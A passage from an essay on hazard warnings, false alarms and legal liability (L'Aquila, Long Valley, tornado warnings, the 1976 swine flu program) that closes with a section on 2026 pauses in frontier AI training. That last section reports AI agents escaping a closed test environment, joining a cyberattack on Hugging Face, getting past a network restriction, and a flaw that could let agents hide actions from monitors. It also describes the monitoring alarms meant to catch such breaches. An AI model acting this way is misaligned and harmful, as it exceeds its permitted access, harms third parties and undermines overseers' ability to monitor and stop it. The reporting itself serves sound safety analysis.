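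On 10 November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists. They convicted De Bernardinis on 13 counts of manslaughter, cleared him of the other 16 and reduced his sentence to a suspended term of two years, according to Eos. Mackinnon (2014) adds that the sentence would not give him a criminal record. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, upheld both results on 20 November 2015. *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, from Italy's national institute of geophysics and volcanology (INGV), reports that the court rejected every appeal against the acquittals.

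The trial judge and the appeal judges disagreed on nearly every step.

| Issue | Trial, 2012 | Appeal, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the meeting | An official meeting, and everyone there knew its public purpose | Too few members for an official meeting; the scientists were advising the department, not the public |
| Content of the assessment | It should have covered weak buildings and how many people were exposed | No rule required that, and the seismology was correct |
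| Statements to the public | All seven were responsible and should have corrected errors | Only the department and De Bernardinis were responsible |
| How to judge guilt | All seven together | Each person by his own role and words |

The last row explains most of the result. When the appeal judges considered what each man had said and what his job was, they found little to blame the scientists for. One of the scientists had also given television interviews after the meeting, but he had said only that nobody can predict earthquakes, and no witness gave his words as a reason for staying at home.

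De Bernardinis's position differed from the scientists' because he was not a seismologist and held public office in the department that had to inform people about risks. He had spoken before hearing the experts and had repeated a false theory. The judges thought he should have listened to the commission first and then reported its conclusions. The Court of Cassation thought it did not matter whether the meeting was official, because the scientists owed the government the best available science either way, while taking precautions was up to the department. Volcanologists also argue about this division between advising and deciding.

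A separate court acquitted Bertolaso in September 2016, finding nothing criminal in his call to Stati (AGI, 2016). He had planned the media operation and described the energy theory in private, but his deputy, who repeated the theory on television, was convicted. The manslaughter case depended on what had influenced residents, and they had heard the interview but not the call. The different outcomes still seem unfair as a judgment of character.

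### A threat to honest advice?

Scientists around the world saw the case as an attack on their profession. About 4,000 people signed a protest petition to Italy's president. Luciano Maiani, the head of the Major Risks Commission in 2012, resigned the day after the first verdict. The Scottish seismologist Ian Main told Scientific American that the possibility of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion".

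The 2012 judgment gave scientists good reason to worry, because it did not make clear what they would have to say to avoid prison. Billi conceded that nobody could predict an earthquake but held that the scientists on trial should have foreseen the risk of one. According to Crispi, many Italian lawyers objected that Billi never called on independent experts to establish what seismologists could have known. He therefore had no sound way to decide whether a better assessment on 31 March would have reached a different conclusion.

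The bereaved families saw the matter differently. Vincenzo Vittorini, a doctor who lost his wife and daughter, said nobody wanted to put science on trial and everyone knew the earthquake could not have been predicted. "All we wanted," he said, "was clearer information on risks in order to make our choices." *The L Aquila Verdict*, an article in Scientific American by the risk writer David Ropeik, quotes him and argues that the convictions punished bad communication. It also blames the scientists for leaving town without speaking and letting an official describe their discussion afterwards. That account is not quite right, because De Bernardinis recorded the interview before the discussion took place, and Barberi attended the press conference.

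The final judgments fit the families' view much better than the scientists' fears. The appeal judges did not punish the scientists for their opinions, and convicted only the defendant who had told people they were safe without any basis. In Physics World, Lucy Jones, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, called this outcome appropriate, but said seismologists should not feel vindicated, because a technically correct forecast is not a good one if people cannot use it correctly.

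Crispi has a serious objection even to this narrower result. Manslaughter requires that the defendant could have foreseen the deaths. The judges showed in detail that De Bernardinis could have foreseen that people would feel reassured, but they said little about whether he could have foreseen a deadly earthquake, except that nobody could rule one out. Almost anything is foreseeable by that standard. But someone who talks a family out of keeping a smoke alarm can know what the alarm is for without expecting a fire. De Bernardinis knew his listeners feared a stronger earthquake, and people indoors would be in the most danger if one came. This strongly supports the view that he was careless, but gives less support to a charge of manslaughter.

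Imperiale and Vanclay think the scientists were treated too leniently. The trial established that Barberi and another defendant, the engineer Mauro Dolce, each telephoned Bertolaso that night to report that the meeting had gone as instructed. The appeal judges found no proof that the scientists had known the department planned a public statement. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* gives some reason to doubt that finding, since it reports that the agenda included advice on how to warn the population. Whatever they knew beforehand, the scientists heard Stati say that she would use their statements to reassure people, and any of them could have objected then. Keeping quiet was a failure of responsibility, but making it a crime would be dangerous, because a prosecutor could then charge an adviser over almost any misuse of accurate advice.

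The prosecution weakened its case against the scientists by giving two contradictory accounts of the meeting. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* points out that prosecutors described it as a media stunt with a predetermined outcome, but also presented De Bernardinis as a victim of the seismologists' superficial analysis. If he had decided in advance what to say, the seismologists could not have misled him later.

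Civil courts have since been harsher to the victims. L'Unione Sarda's *Earthquake in L'Aquila, the shock sentence* describes a ruling that held some of those who died in a collapsed building 30% responsible because they had stayed inside. In July 2024 another court found seven young victims at fault and ordered their relatives to pay legal costs, according to ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024). L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that the judges saw no certain evidence that official reassurance had influenced the victims. The rulings concern different people from the 13 in the criminal case, so they do not strictly contradict it. But it is hard to defend calling people reckless for staying indoors when a senior official had just told the whole city there was no danger.

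### Publishing the probabilities

The government authorized the international commission on earthquake forecasting two weeks after the earthquake. Bertolaso appointed its ten members, who came from nine countries and were chaired by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan. Bertolaso was an odd person to choose the commission, and in its final report, dated five days after a judge sent Dolce to trial, the commission thanks him and Dolce for their support. Even so, its advice would have made Bertolaso's media move much harder.

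The commission recommended that Italy regularly publish short-term earthquake probabilities from an official source, even when nothing unusual is happening. It said experts should test the forecasting models against earthquakes that occur after the forecast, as well as old records. It also said officials should decide in advance which probability triggers which alert, by comparing costs and benefits, and should use what social scientists know about communicating risk. The commission mainly argued that when authorities say nothing, rumors and amateur predictions take the place of official information. Under such a system, De Bernardinis would have had a number to report on 31 March, and journalists could have asked him whether "no danger" was consistent with it.

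INGV forecasts earthquakes across Italy, but as of 2024 the forecasts went to the civil protection department and not to the public. By then New Zealand and the United States were publishing aftershock forecasts. INGV's system combines three statistical models of how earthquakes trigger one another to calculate the chance of earthquakes over the coming week. It updates the figures daily and after stronger shocks. Over its first ten years, it forecast earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more better than a constant long-term average would have.

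Critics of publication argue that such low probabilities help no one. A mayor cannot evacuate a city over a 1 in 1,000 chance, and residents may hear "very unlikely" as "it won't happen", which would falsely reassure them, as De Bernardinis did. Jordan's commission itself acknowledged that nobody had convincingly shown the benefit of short-term forecasts over long-term hazard maps. The maps already showed L'Aquila in one of Italy's most dangerous zones, and governments can use them to decide where to strengthen buildings, which protects people whether or not a swarm precedes the earthquake.

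The critics are right about evacuating the city, but a resident can take the much smaller step of sleeping in a car. Suppose the chance of a destructive earthquake tonight is 1 in 1,000. The 2009 earthquake killed about 0.4% of L'Aquila's roughly 70,000 residents, counting all the dead as residents, so an average resident's chance of dying tonight is about 4 in a million. If we value a life at €5 million, as in the evacuation example but in euros, avoiding that risk is worth about €20. Few people would spend a cold night in a car for that. But if someone's old stone house gives them a 10% chance of dying in such an earthquake, their risk tonight is 1 in 10,000, and avoiding it is worth €500.

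So a forecast that is useless to one household can help its neighbor, but only if the neighbor knows their house is weak. For this reason, Imperiale and Vanclay's complaint about the meeting has some merit. Government experts had known for at least 20 years that many buildings in L'Aquila were vulnerable, and the appeal judges thought that experts who already knew this had no need to discuss it among themselves. But residents needed that information more than they needed a better forecast.

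### Ontake and Whakaari

The Japanese volcano Ontake erupted in 2014 while its alert was still at the lowest level. Injured climbers and bereaved relatives sued the national government and the prefecture for 376 million yen. In July 2022 a district court found that the Japan Meteorological Agency had been careless in keeping the level unchanged after signs that the ground might be swelling. It still dismissed the claim, because even a proper review might not have led the agency to raise the level and close the area around the crater before the eruption. The Tokyo High Court rejected an appeal in October 2024, finding that the agency's decision was not unreasonable enough to be unlawful.

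The plaintiffs faced a problem of proof similar to the one at L'Aquila, but theirs concerned what officials would have done. Nobody had issued an alert that could have kept climbers away, so the plaintiffs had to show that the agency would have issued one in time.

At Whakaari, or White Island, in New Zealand, scientists raised the alert level three weeks before the eruption of December 2019, but tour companies kept taking visitors to the crater. Of the 47 people on the island, 22 died. The workplace safety regulator charged 13 organizations and individuals, and several tour operators pleaded guilty. A judge also convicted the company that controlled access to the island, but the High Court overturned that conviction in February 2025 because the company had granted access without managing the tours. GNS Science, which sets the alert level, was fined NZ$54,000 after admitting an offense that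 concerned the safety of helicopter pilots it had hired to fly its staff to the island, not its warnings to the public.

In all three countries, the scientists who assessed the hazard were left with no lasting conviction for their assessment. The six Italians were not finally cleared until six and a half years after the earthquake, three of them after being sentenced to six years in prison.

### The law and the adviser's threshold

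Courts are more likely to examine a missed disaster than a false alarm, because people have died or been injured and their relatives want an explanation. After an unnecessary evacuation, thousands of people have each lost some income or a few nights' sleep, and the official can usually point to a lawful order. Private citizens, however, may face legal trouble for raising a false alarm. This is an offense in Italy, and the authorities reported Giuliani to the police for it before the earthquake. At the meeting of 31 March, a regional official said the police had identified the people causing alarm.

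The cost-loss threshold can describe the effect on an adviser. Suppose a false alarm would damage an adviser's career by 1 unit and a miss by 20. The adviser then does better to warn whenever the probability of disaster is above 1/21, or about 5%. If the threat of prison raises the harm from a miss to 200 units, that personal threshold falls to 0.5%. This is close to the 0.67% calculated earlier for evacuating an imaginary town, but far below the 10% threshold that Marzocchi and Woo found for Vesuvius. A criminal penalty doesn't depend on what an evacuation costs, so it would produce the right threshold only by luck.

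Something like this may have happened in Garfagnana, in northern Tuscany, three months after the first verdict. On the evening of 31 January 2013, after a magnitude 4.8 earthquake and some smaller shocks, authorities passed on a warning from seismologists, and thousands of people spent the night outside. No strong earthquake followed. Critics blamed the warning on fear of prosecution. But one night out of unsafe buildings is also a fairly easy precaution, and nobody can tell what the officials would have done without the verdict.

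Advisers can also protect themselves by saying as little as possible. The courts' final rulings in the L'Aquila case punished false reassurance, so a cautious official could conclude that silence is safer than honestly saying the danger is low. Silence would leave people with the rumors that worried Jordan's commission. Saying that an earthquake "cannot be ruled out" is equally safe for the adviser and almost as useless to the public, because it is true of any earthquake anywhere.

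Domenico Notaro, writing in Amato, Amato and colleagues (2017), *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico*, explains that the Court of Cassation did place one important limit on officials' liability. It moved away from its earlier ruling on the 1998 mudslides at Sarno, which required officials to imagine the most destructive outcome possible. He welcomes this, but doubts that criminal law can deal with failures spread across a whole organization. At L'Aquila, a criminal court had to look for individuals to convict, although Bertolaso had planned the message, Stati had welcomed it, De Bernardinis had broadcast it, the scientists had let it stand and earlier governments had left the buildings weak.

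American law already largely protects forecasters. Fishermen's families sued the federal government after the National Weather Service failed to forecast a storm in 1980, arguing that the government should have repaired a broken weather buoy. They won at trial but lost on appeal in 1986, because the law exempts the government from liability for this kind of policy choice.

Limited legal protection would suit advisers better than complete immunity. It would cover an official who follows an agreed threshold, and a scientist who gives an honest probability with its uncertainty, even if the less likely outcome occurs. A volcanologist who honestly puts the chance of an eruption at 5% should not face trial if the volcano erupts. The protection would not cover hiding evidence, inventing a scientific basis for a decision already made, or promising safety that no evidence supports.

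Good faith alone would be too weak a test, because De Bernardinis may well have believed the energy theory, which his superior had repeated the day before. Courts should also consider whether the speaker had reasonable grounds and had checked with people who knew the subject. Even if individuals were protected from prison, the state would need to compensate victims when its agencies were careless, and an independent inquiry would have to establish what had gone wrong.

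Publishing the advice immediately would also protect both sides. A defense lawyer told the trial court that nobody had published the minutes of the 31 March meeting before the earthquake, and the formal version is dated 6 April. If the commission had published them on the evening of the meeting, residents could have read Barberi's remark that a large earthquake would come sooner or later, and compared it with what De Bernardinis was saying on television.

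## Ending an alert and keeping trust after a false alarm

A disaster shows that the alarm before it was needed, but when nothing happens, someone has to decide that the danger has passed, and people will blame that person if it hasn't.

A drop in activity is only weak evidence of safety. Hill, Dzurisin and colleagues (2002), in *Response Plan for Volcano Hazards in the Long Valley Caldera*, report that at many volcanoes unrest dies down just before an eruption, commonly for a few hours to a few days. Suppose that 30 of 100 episodes of severe unrest end in an eruption, that activity pauses before 12 of those eruptions, and that it dies down for good in the other 70 episodes. When activity first drops, an official can't tell a pause from a real ending, and the chance of an eruption is still 12/82, or 15%. If ten of the 12 pauses end in an eruption within a week, the chance after a quiet week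 is 2/72, or 3%.

The threshold for ending an evacuation also differs from the threshold for starting one. In the illustrative evacuation above, evacuating each person cost $10,000. If half of that pays for moving people out and back, sending them home early can save only the other half, so it can be right to keep people away at a probability that would have been too low to justify moving them. But each extra week usually hurts more than the last, as people run out of savings and lose their jobs.

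Officials also have a personal reason to delay ending an alert. An eruption just after evacuees return could end an official's career, while the hardship of an unnecessary week away falls on the evacuees.

### Fixed dates, renewals and open-ended alerts

Rules for ending an alert differ mainly in who has to act.

| Rule | Example | Who has to act | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Japan's one-week earthquake advisories | Nobody | The danger may outlast the date |
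| Expiry unless renewed | The color codes at Long Valley; WHO's temporary recommendations | Whoever wants the alert to continue | Renewal can become routine |
| Open-ended | The volcano notice at Long Valley in 1982 | Whoever wants the alert to end | The alert may outlast its reasons, or end for bad ones |

Volcanic unrest can stop and start again, unlike the danger after a large earthquake, so the Long Valley plan timed the end of each alert from when activity fell below the criteria for its color, rather than setting a fixed date. A yellow alert, for intense unrest, lasted another 14 days. An orange alert, for a likely eruption within hours or days, lasted another seven days and then dropped to yellow. A red alert, for an eruption in progress, dropped to orange after one day. Each change was automatic unless the scientist in charge extended the alert.

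Hill and colleagues give a reason for each period. A week is longer than most pauses before an eruption. The second week under yellow kept staff and instruments in the field, which cost less than sending them home and having to bring them back. The one-day delay after an eruption was meant to keep the alert from switching confusingly between red and orange.

Under these rules, the scientist in charge has to justify continuing an alert, not ending it. If an eruption follows the end of an alert, the scientist can point to a rule that everyone knew beforehand. The rules still leave room for judgment. As of early 2002, activity at Long Valley had never reached the criteria for orange, so that part of the plan was untested.

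### Mammoth Lakes

Long Valley had good reason to adopt such rules, because the notice of potential volcanic hazard that USGS issued there on 28 May 1982 had no end date. The notice was the lowest of three warning levels and followed two years of earthquake swarms and rising ground. Procedures for passing information between the federal and state governments delayed it, so residents of Mammoth Lakes first read about it in a newspaper, just before a holiday weekend.

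The Los Angeles Times article *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022) describes what followed. Scientists found threatening messages in their cars, and an estate agent told David Hill, who led the monitoring, that somebody might put a bomb in his car. Restaurants and hotels put up signs saying that geologists were not welcome. Estate agents claimed that sales had fallen by as much as half. Dozens of businesses reportedly closed, and about 40% of residents reportedly left within two years.

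The notice probably caused only part of those losses. The earthquakes of 1980 and January 1983 would have put off some visitors anyway. The United States was also in a deep recession in 1982, with mortgage rates of around 16%, which would have made holiday homes harder to sell. The estimates come largely from people who blamed USGS, and nobody seems to have compared Mammoth Lakes with a similar resort that had no volcano.

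USGS headquarters ended the notice in 1984, which satisfied the town but not the scientists who studied the area. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*, headquarters replaced the three levels with two, an informal and a formal alert, and then declared that an eruption posed no immediate threat. Earthquakes and ground movement had decreased by then, but headquarters had not discussed the new definitions with the scientists, one of whom said that the geology "hasn't really changed."

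Gary Flynn, the deputy mayor, said he and others had lobbied hard with letters and phone calls. The USGS director admitted receiving many critical letters but denied that they had influenced him. He argued that the old alert levels, borrowed from weather forecasting, suited hurricanes better than eruptions. He may be right, but an agency that abolishes an alert category during a dispute over that alert will struggle to convince people that the dispute wasn't the reason. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI developers will face similar trouble, because false positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax safety standards.

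The town's dislike of the subject also made it less safe. Flynn took credit for naming the new escape road the "Mammoth Lakes Scenic Loop." No signs in town pointed drivers to it, because he thought signs would make people ask about volcanoes. He expected sheriff's deputies to direct traffic there in an emergency.

Hill spent years traveling between his office and the town to repair relations, giving talks and handing out a pamphlet on living with a restless volcano. Field trips with the scientists worked particularly well. Residents took more than a decade to accept that the hazard was real. In 2019 USGS helped run a course on volcanic crises in the town's fire house.

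A community can be angry about a false alarm and still intend to obey the next one. Flynn blamed USGS for the town's losses, but he was still confident that its scientists would give ample warning of an eruption.

### Do people ignore the next warning?

The cry-wolf effect is easiest to study with tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many warnings and about three-quarters are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). After controlling for other influences, such as a tornado's strength and the warning time, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

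That is a large effect on the outcome that matters most. But the study did not measure whether the victims had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to see or houses that are easier to destroy, and statistical controls may not fully account for these differences.

Simmons and Sutter also estimated that trading more misses for fewer false alarms, or the reverse, would not reduce casualties, because the two effects would roughly cancel out. American forecasters have since become more reluctant to issue warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that this has reduced false alarms, but forecasters now miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover.

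LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect in a laboratory. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the full results for 354 students who each managed a town's roads for 60 imaginary winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Most students received advice from a computer, and the chance of freezing at which it recommended salting differed between groups. Some also saw the probability of freezing.

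| Computer advised salting at | False alarms, as a share of advice to salt | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average expected cost, advice only | Average expected cost, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students whose advice had the most false alarms had an average cost of $1,084, the same as students who received no advice, and they trusted the advice least. But students also stopped following the advice when it missed too many freezing nights. At the 40% setting, they did what the computer recommended no more often than students who had never seen its advice.

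The experiment also tested the idea behind Roulston and Smith's model, that forecasters should warn less often so that more people obey. Raising the setting from 20% to 30% did not significantly change decisions, trust or obedience. At the 20% setting, showing people the probability reduced the average cost by $59 a night and made them follow the advice more often. But the students risked only a small cash prize and learned after every decision whether it had been right. The false-alarm rates also ranged only from 53% to 68%, so a wider range might have produced a larger effect.

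Surveys conflict. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and matched their answers to records of tornado warnings in their counties. On average, 87–88% of the warnings in those counties had been false alarms, but people estimated 39%. Their estimates did not correlate with the actual ratio, which also did not predict whether they reported taking shelter or other action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report having acted.

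The respondents mostly felt relieved and grateful after a false alarm, and were no angrier than they had been during the warning. Fifty-eight percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow instructions, while 38 percent said they would second-guess it.

Lim and colleagues acknowledge that others have found the opposite. In a 2015 study, Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people in counties that had tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher actual false alarm ratios took less protective action, although respondents' estimates of those ratios were just as inaccurate. In 2017, Jauernic and van den Broeke found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to seek shelter.

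The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. A county's record shows what forecasters did, but residents may not have noticed a warning for a storm 30 kilometers away, or may count a near miss as a correct warning. What people tell an interviewer about the next tornado may differ from what they do when a siren wakes them at night. Surveys miss anyone who ignored a warning and died, while casualty figures count those people but don't record what they were thinking. In the survey by Lim and colleagues, nearly all the counties had high false-alarm ratios, which makes an effect harder to detect.

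The cry-wolf effect is probably real, but smaller and less automatic than officials tend to assume. Overestimating it can be dangerous. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, cautions that officials may delay or play down flood and bushfire warnings because they worry that the public is tired of them.

Few towns face two volcanic evacuations, so researchers can't run the same statistical analysis for volcanoes. The tornado results may not apply to them, because a tornado warning usually keeps people in a safe room for less than an hour. An evacuation can cost people months of income, as it did on Guadeloupe, where residents did not return to Basse-Terre until December. The evidence on expensive false alarms comes from individual cases, and one of the best documented concerns a vaccine.

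### The pandemic that never came

In February 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), sent the government a memorandum asking it to buy vaccine for the entire population and vaccinate everyone that autumn. He gave the government two weeks to decide. President Gerald Ford announced the program the same month.

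Vaccination began on 1 October, after Congress agreed that the government would take over the manufacturers' liability. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination. A CDC official explained that, among people aged 70 to 74, about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 die on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a vaccination. He was right, but CDC had not told the public to expect such deaths. The states soon resumed, and weekly vaccinations rose from 2.4 million to 6.4 million by mid-November.

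In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. More cases followed there and in other states, and a CDC survey of neurologists in 11 states suggested that vaccinated people had a higher risk of the syndrome. The government suspended the program on 16 December. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, according to *Starting and Stopping*, a chapter of the main history of the program. Only one more case of swine flu without a direct link to pigs had appeared that autumn.

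*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the risk from the 1976 influenza vaccine at about ten extra cases of the syndrome per million vaccinations, or some 400 in all. The article also gives a death rate of 3–10% for the disease. If that rate applied to these patients, the vaccine killed between 12 and 40 people.

Joseph Califano became health secretary in January 1977 and soon had to decide whether to release the remaining vaccine. He asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. In "Reflections", the concluding chapter of *The Swine Flu Affair*, they argue that Sencer should have separated the decision to order the vaccine from the decision to use it. They did not blame the government for preparing. Manufacturers needed an order quickly because they grew the virus in eggs, which they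 had to buy in advance, but nobody needed to decide in March whether to use the vaccine in October.

The government could have made and stored the vaccine, then announced what would trigger vaccinations, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Without such a condition, Ford had no clear reason to change the plan when months passed without one.

Sencer's argument deserves more weight than the program's reputation suggests. The influenza pandemic of 1957 killed at least 70,000 Americans (about 400 per million). In a similar pandemic, a vaccine that prevented half the deaths would save 200 people per million and kill at most one. Counting only deaths, vaccinating everyone would then be better than never vaccinating anyone if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.5%. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) still held that overreacting is better than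 underreacting when lives are at stake.

But the government could also have kept the vaccine ready. Leading skeptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that their states could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. If so, waiting would have avoided nearly all the harm at modest risk. But the skeptics said this afterward, and two months might have been too slow for a virus that could travel by air. The choice depended on how fast the states could vaccinate, which the government should have investigated before announcing anything.

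Neustadt and Fineberg suggest asking what evidence would make officials change course, and what they would do instead. Russell Alexander, one of Sencer's advisers, had in effect asked this at the time. An answer in March would have given the program a rule for standing down. Instead, the program ended because of a side effect. Officials could not ask people to consent to a risk that nobody had measured, so they paused the program to measure it. After the autumn's troubles, everyone understood that it would not restart.

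### What helps people trust the next alarm

Of the remedies discussed here, only stating the probability has experimental support. People who know that an alarm meant a 20% chance of disaster have less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens. In 1976, Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to put a number on the danger. They told the government that a pandemic was a strong possibility of unknown probability. Neustadt and Fineberg report that some of the scientists involved did estimate the chances, but only as a favor to a colleague who was writing a paper.

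Forecasters can't always give a probability. Hill and colleagues declined to attach probabilities to the Long Valley colors because nobody had recorded the signs before the area's last eruption, about 250 years earlier. Asking experts for estimates could have produced a rough range, but the experiment used reliable weather forecasts, so it can't show whether people would trust experts' guesses as much.

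The evidence for giving reasons at the time comes from case histories. CDC's explanation of the Pittsburgh deaths was correct, but it came after the headlines and could easily sound like an excuse. Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should have briefed states, doctors and journalists in advance. Some officials had kept quiet because they feared that fewer people would agree to vaccination. Mammoth Lakes residents also heard the news before the reasons for the notice. The town was so small that the scientists could have explained in person that the notice was the lowest level and what people were being asked to do.

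There is less evidence that compensation helps. After the 1976 vaccinations, the government paid people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome without requiring proof of negligence. That was fair, since they had accepted a risk for everyone's benefit, but nobody has shown that it made others more willing to accept the next vaccine. Another argument for compensation comes from Mammoth Lakes, where businesses that expected to bear the whole loss had a strong reason to fight the alert.

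Compensating businesses for lost trade would be difficult, because owners could exaggerate their losses and no one could separate the effect of a notice from the effect of an earthquake or a recession. It would be simpler to pay a fixed daily amount when officials order people to leave or businesses to close. The money should come from a national fund, since an agency that had to pay out of its own budget might hesitate to raise an alarm.

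The last remedy is a public review after false alarms as well as misses, and the evidence for it again comes from cases. Officials learn to warn too often if they are investigated only for misses, and to stay silent if they are criticized only for false alarms. A review can also distinguish a reasonable false alarm from a careless one, if officials wrote down their assumptions beforehand. Neustadt and Fineberg list more than a dozen assumptions that Sencer's plan depended on, including one dose per person, favorable publicity and no need for new liability laws. Several had proved wrong by the summer, but no one had set them out in March as conditions for continuing.

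Califano commissioned his review although the program was already over and belonged to the previous administration. Headquarters designed a new warning system for Mammoth Lakes, and many residents took it as an admission that there had never been any danger.

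## Warning signs and pauses in frontier AI training so far

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models after its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, took unauthorized actions on the internet. Anthropic then postponed its next model although nothing had gone wrong. The companies made all three decisions themselves because no outside authority had the power to.

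### What could count as a warning sign

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Pistillo and Stix proposed that developers watch for precursory capabilities, the lesser abilities that come before dangerous ones. OpenAI acted on a somewhat similar sign on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A model would need that level of skill to break out of a well-defended system, but the skill is more than a precursor because it is dangerous in itself, for example if criminals get hold of the model.

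AI's growing contribution to AI research could also be a warning sign. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Faster research leaves less time to act on every other warning sign. Suppose a dangerous ability appears 12 months after its precursor, and a developer tests for the precursor every eight months. The developer will always find the precursor before the ability appears. If research doubles in speed, the gap shrinks to six months, and some tests will find the precursor only after the ability has appeared.

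The remaining candidate is an incident during training or testing. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that thousands of its agents had escaped the closed environment where it was testing them. Hundreds had joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

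The damage was small, but Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that more capable agents with the same attitudes could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident resembles the steam explosions at La Soufrière, which were minor and gave no way to tell whether magma would follow. Amodei gives no probability, and his argument assumes that developers will not have improved their agents' behavior by then.

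Incident counts can mislead in the same way as counts of volcanic unrest. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. OpenAI had begun a broad review of its models' activity after the July attack, so the number may reflect a more thorough search as much as worse behavior.

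### Three pauses

| | OpenAI, first pause | OpenAI, second pause | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Late July 2026 | Announced 25 September 2026 | Announced 30 November 2026 |
| Trigger | The attack on Hugging Face; later also the evidence about Astra | On 20 September an agent got past a network restriction | None; Amodei called the delay proactive |
| What stopped | One stage of training for the latest models, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Training and all other use of the most capable models | The first stage of training for the next model |
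| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Condition for resuming | Each job had to meet new security requirements | OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own defenses again | A date: January 2027 at the earliest |
| Resumed | In stages from August | 1 October | Not yet, as of early December |

In the first pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It also stopped research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then let them restart one at a time. When OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while it studied the behavior of smaller ones.

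OpenAI also introduced an alarm with a deadline. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Briefly stopping one job disrupts little, so it can be nearly automatic, like the telephone calls and standby buses at a volcano, but stopping a whole training program remained a decision for OpenAI's management.

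The second incident came 33 days after that announcement. Kahn concludes that the August measures were not enough, and OpenAI's own acknowledgement of a gap in its network controls supports this. This time OpenAI published a condition for resuming. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, at most 11 days after the incident. According to Reuters, it did not announce this until 23 October. The models now train without internet access. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, this will continue until OpenAI considers its safeguards sufficient.

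A published condition is better than none, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the condition, and outsiders had some reason to want a second opinion. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, disclosed that a trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

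Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its control over them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 with an argument about what happens when only one developer pauses, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but it delayed a model three months later.

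Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the delay was meant to address safety and security concerns. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Delaying training without waiting for an incident means that nobody has to be hurt or hacked first. But outsiders will find it harder to judge when such a delay should end, because there is no particular fault to repair.

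Governments had little part in this. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra's release. A company with less cautious managers, or one closer to running out of money, could have kept training without telling anyone.

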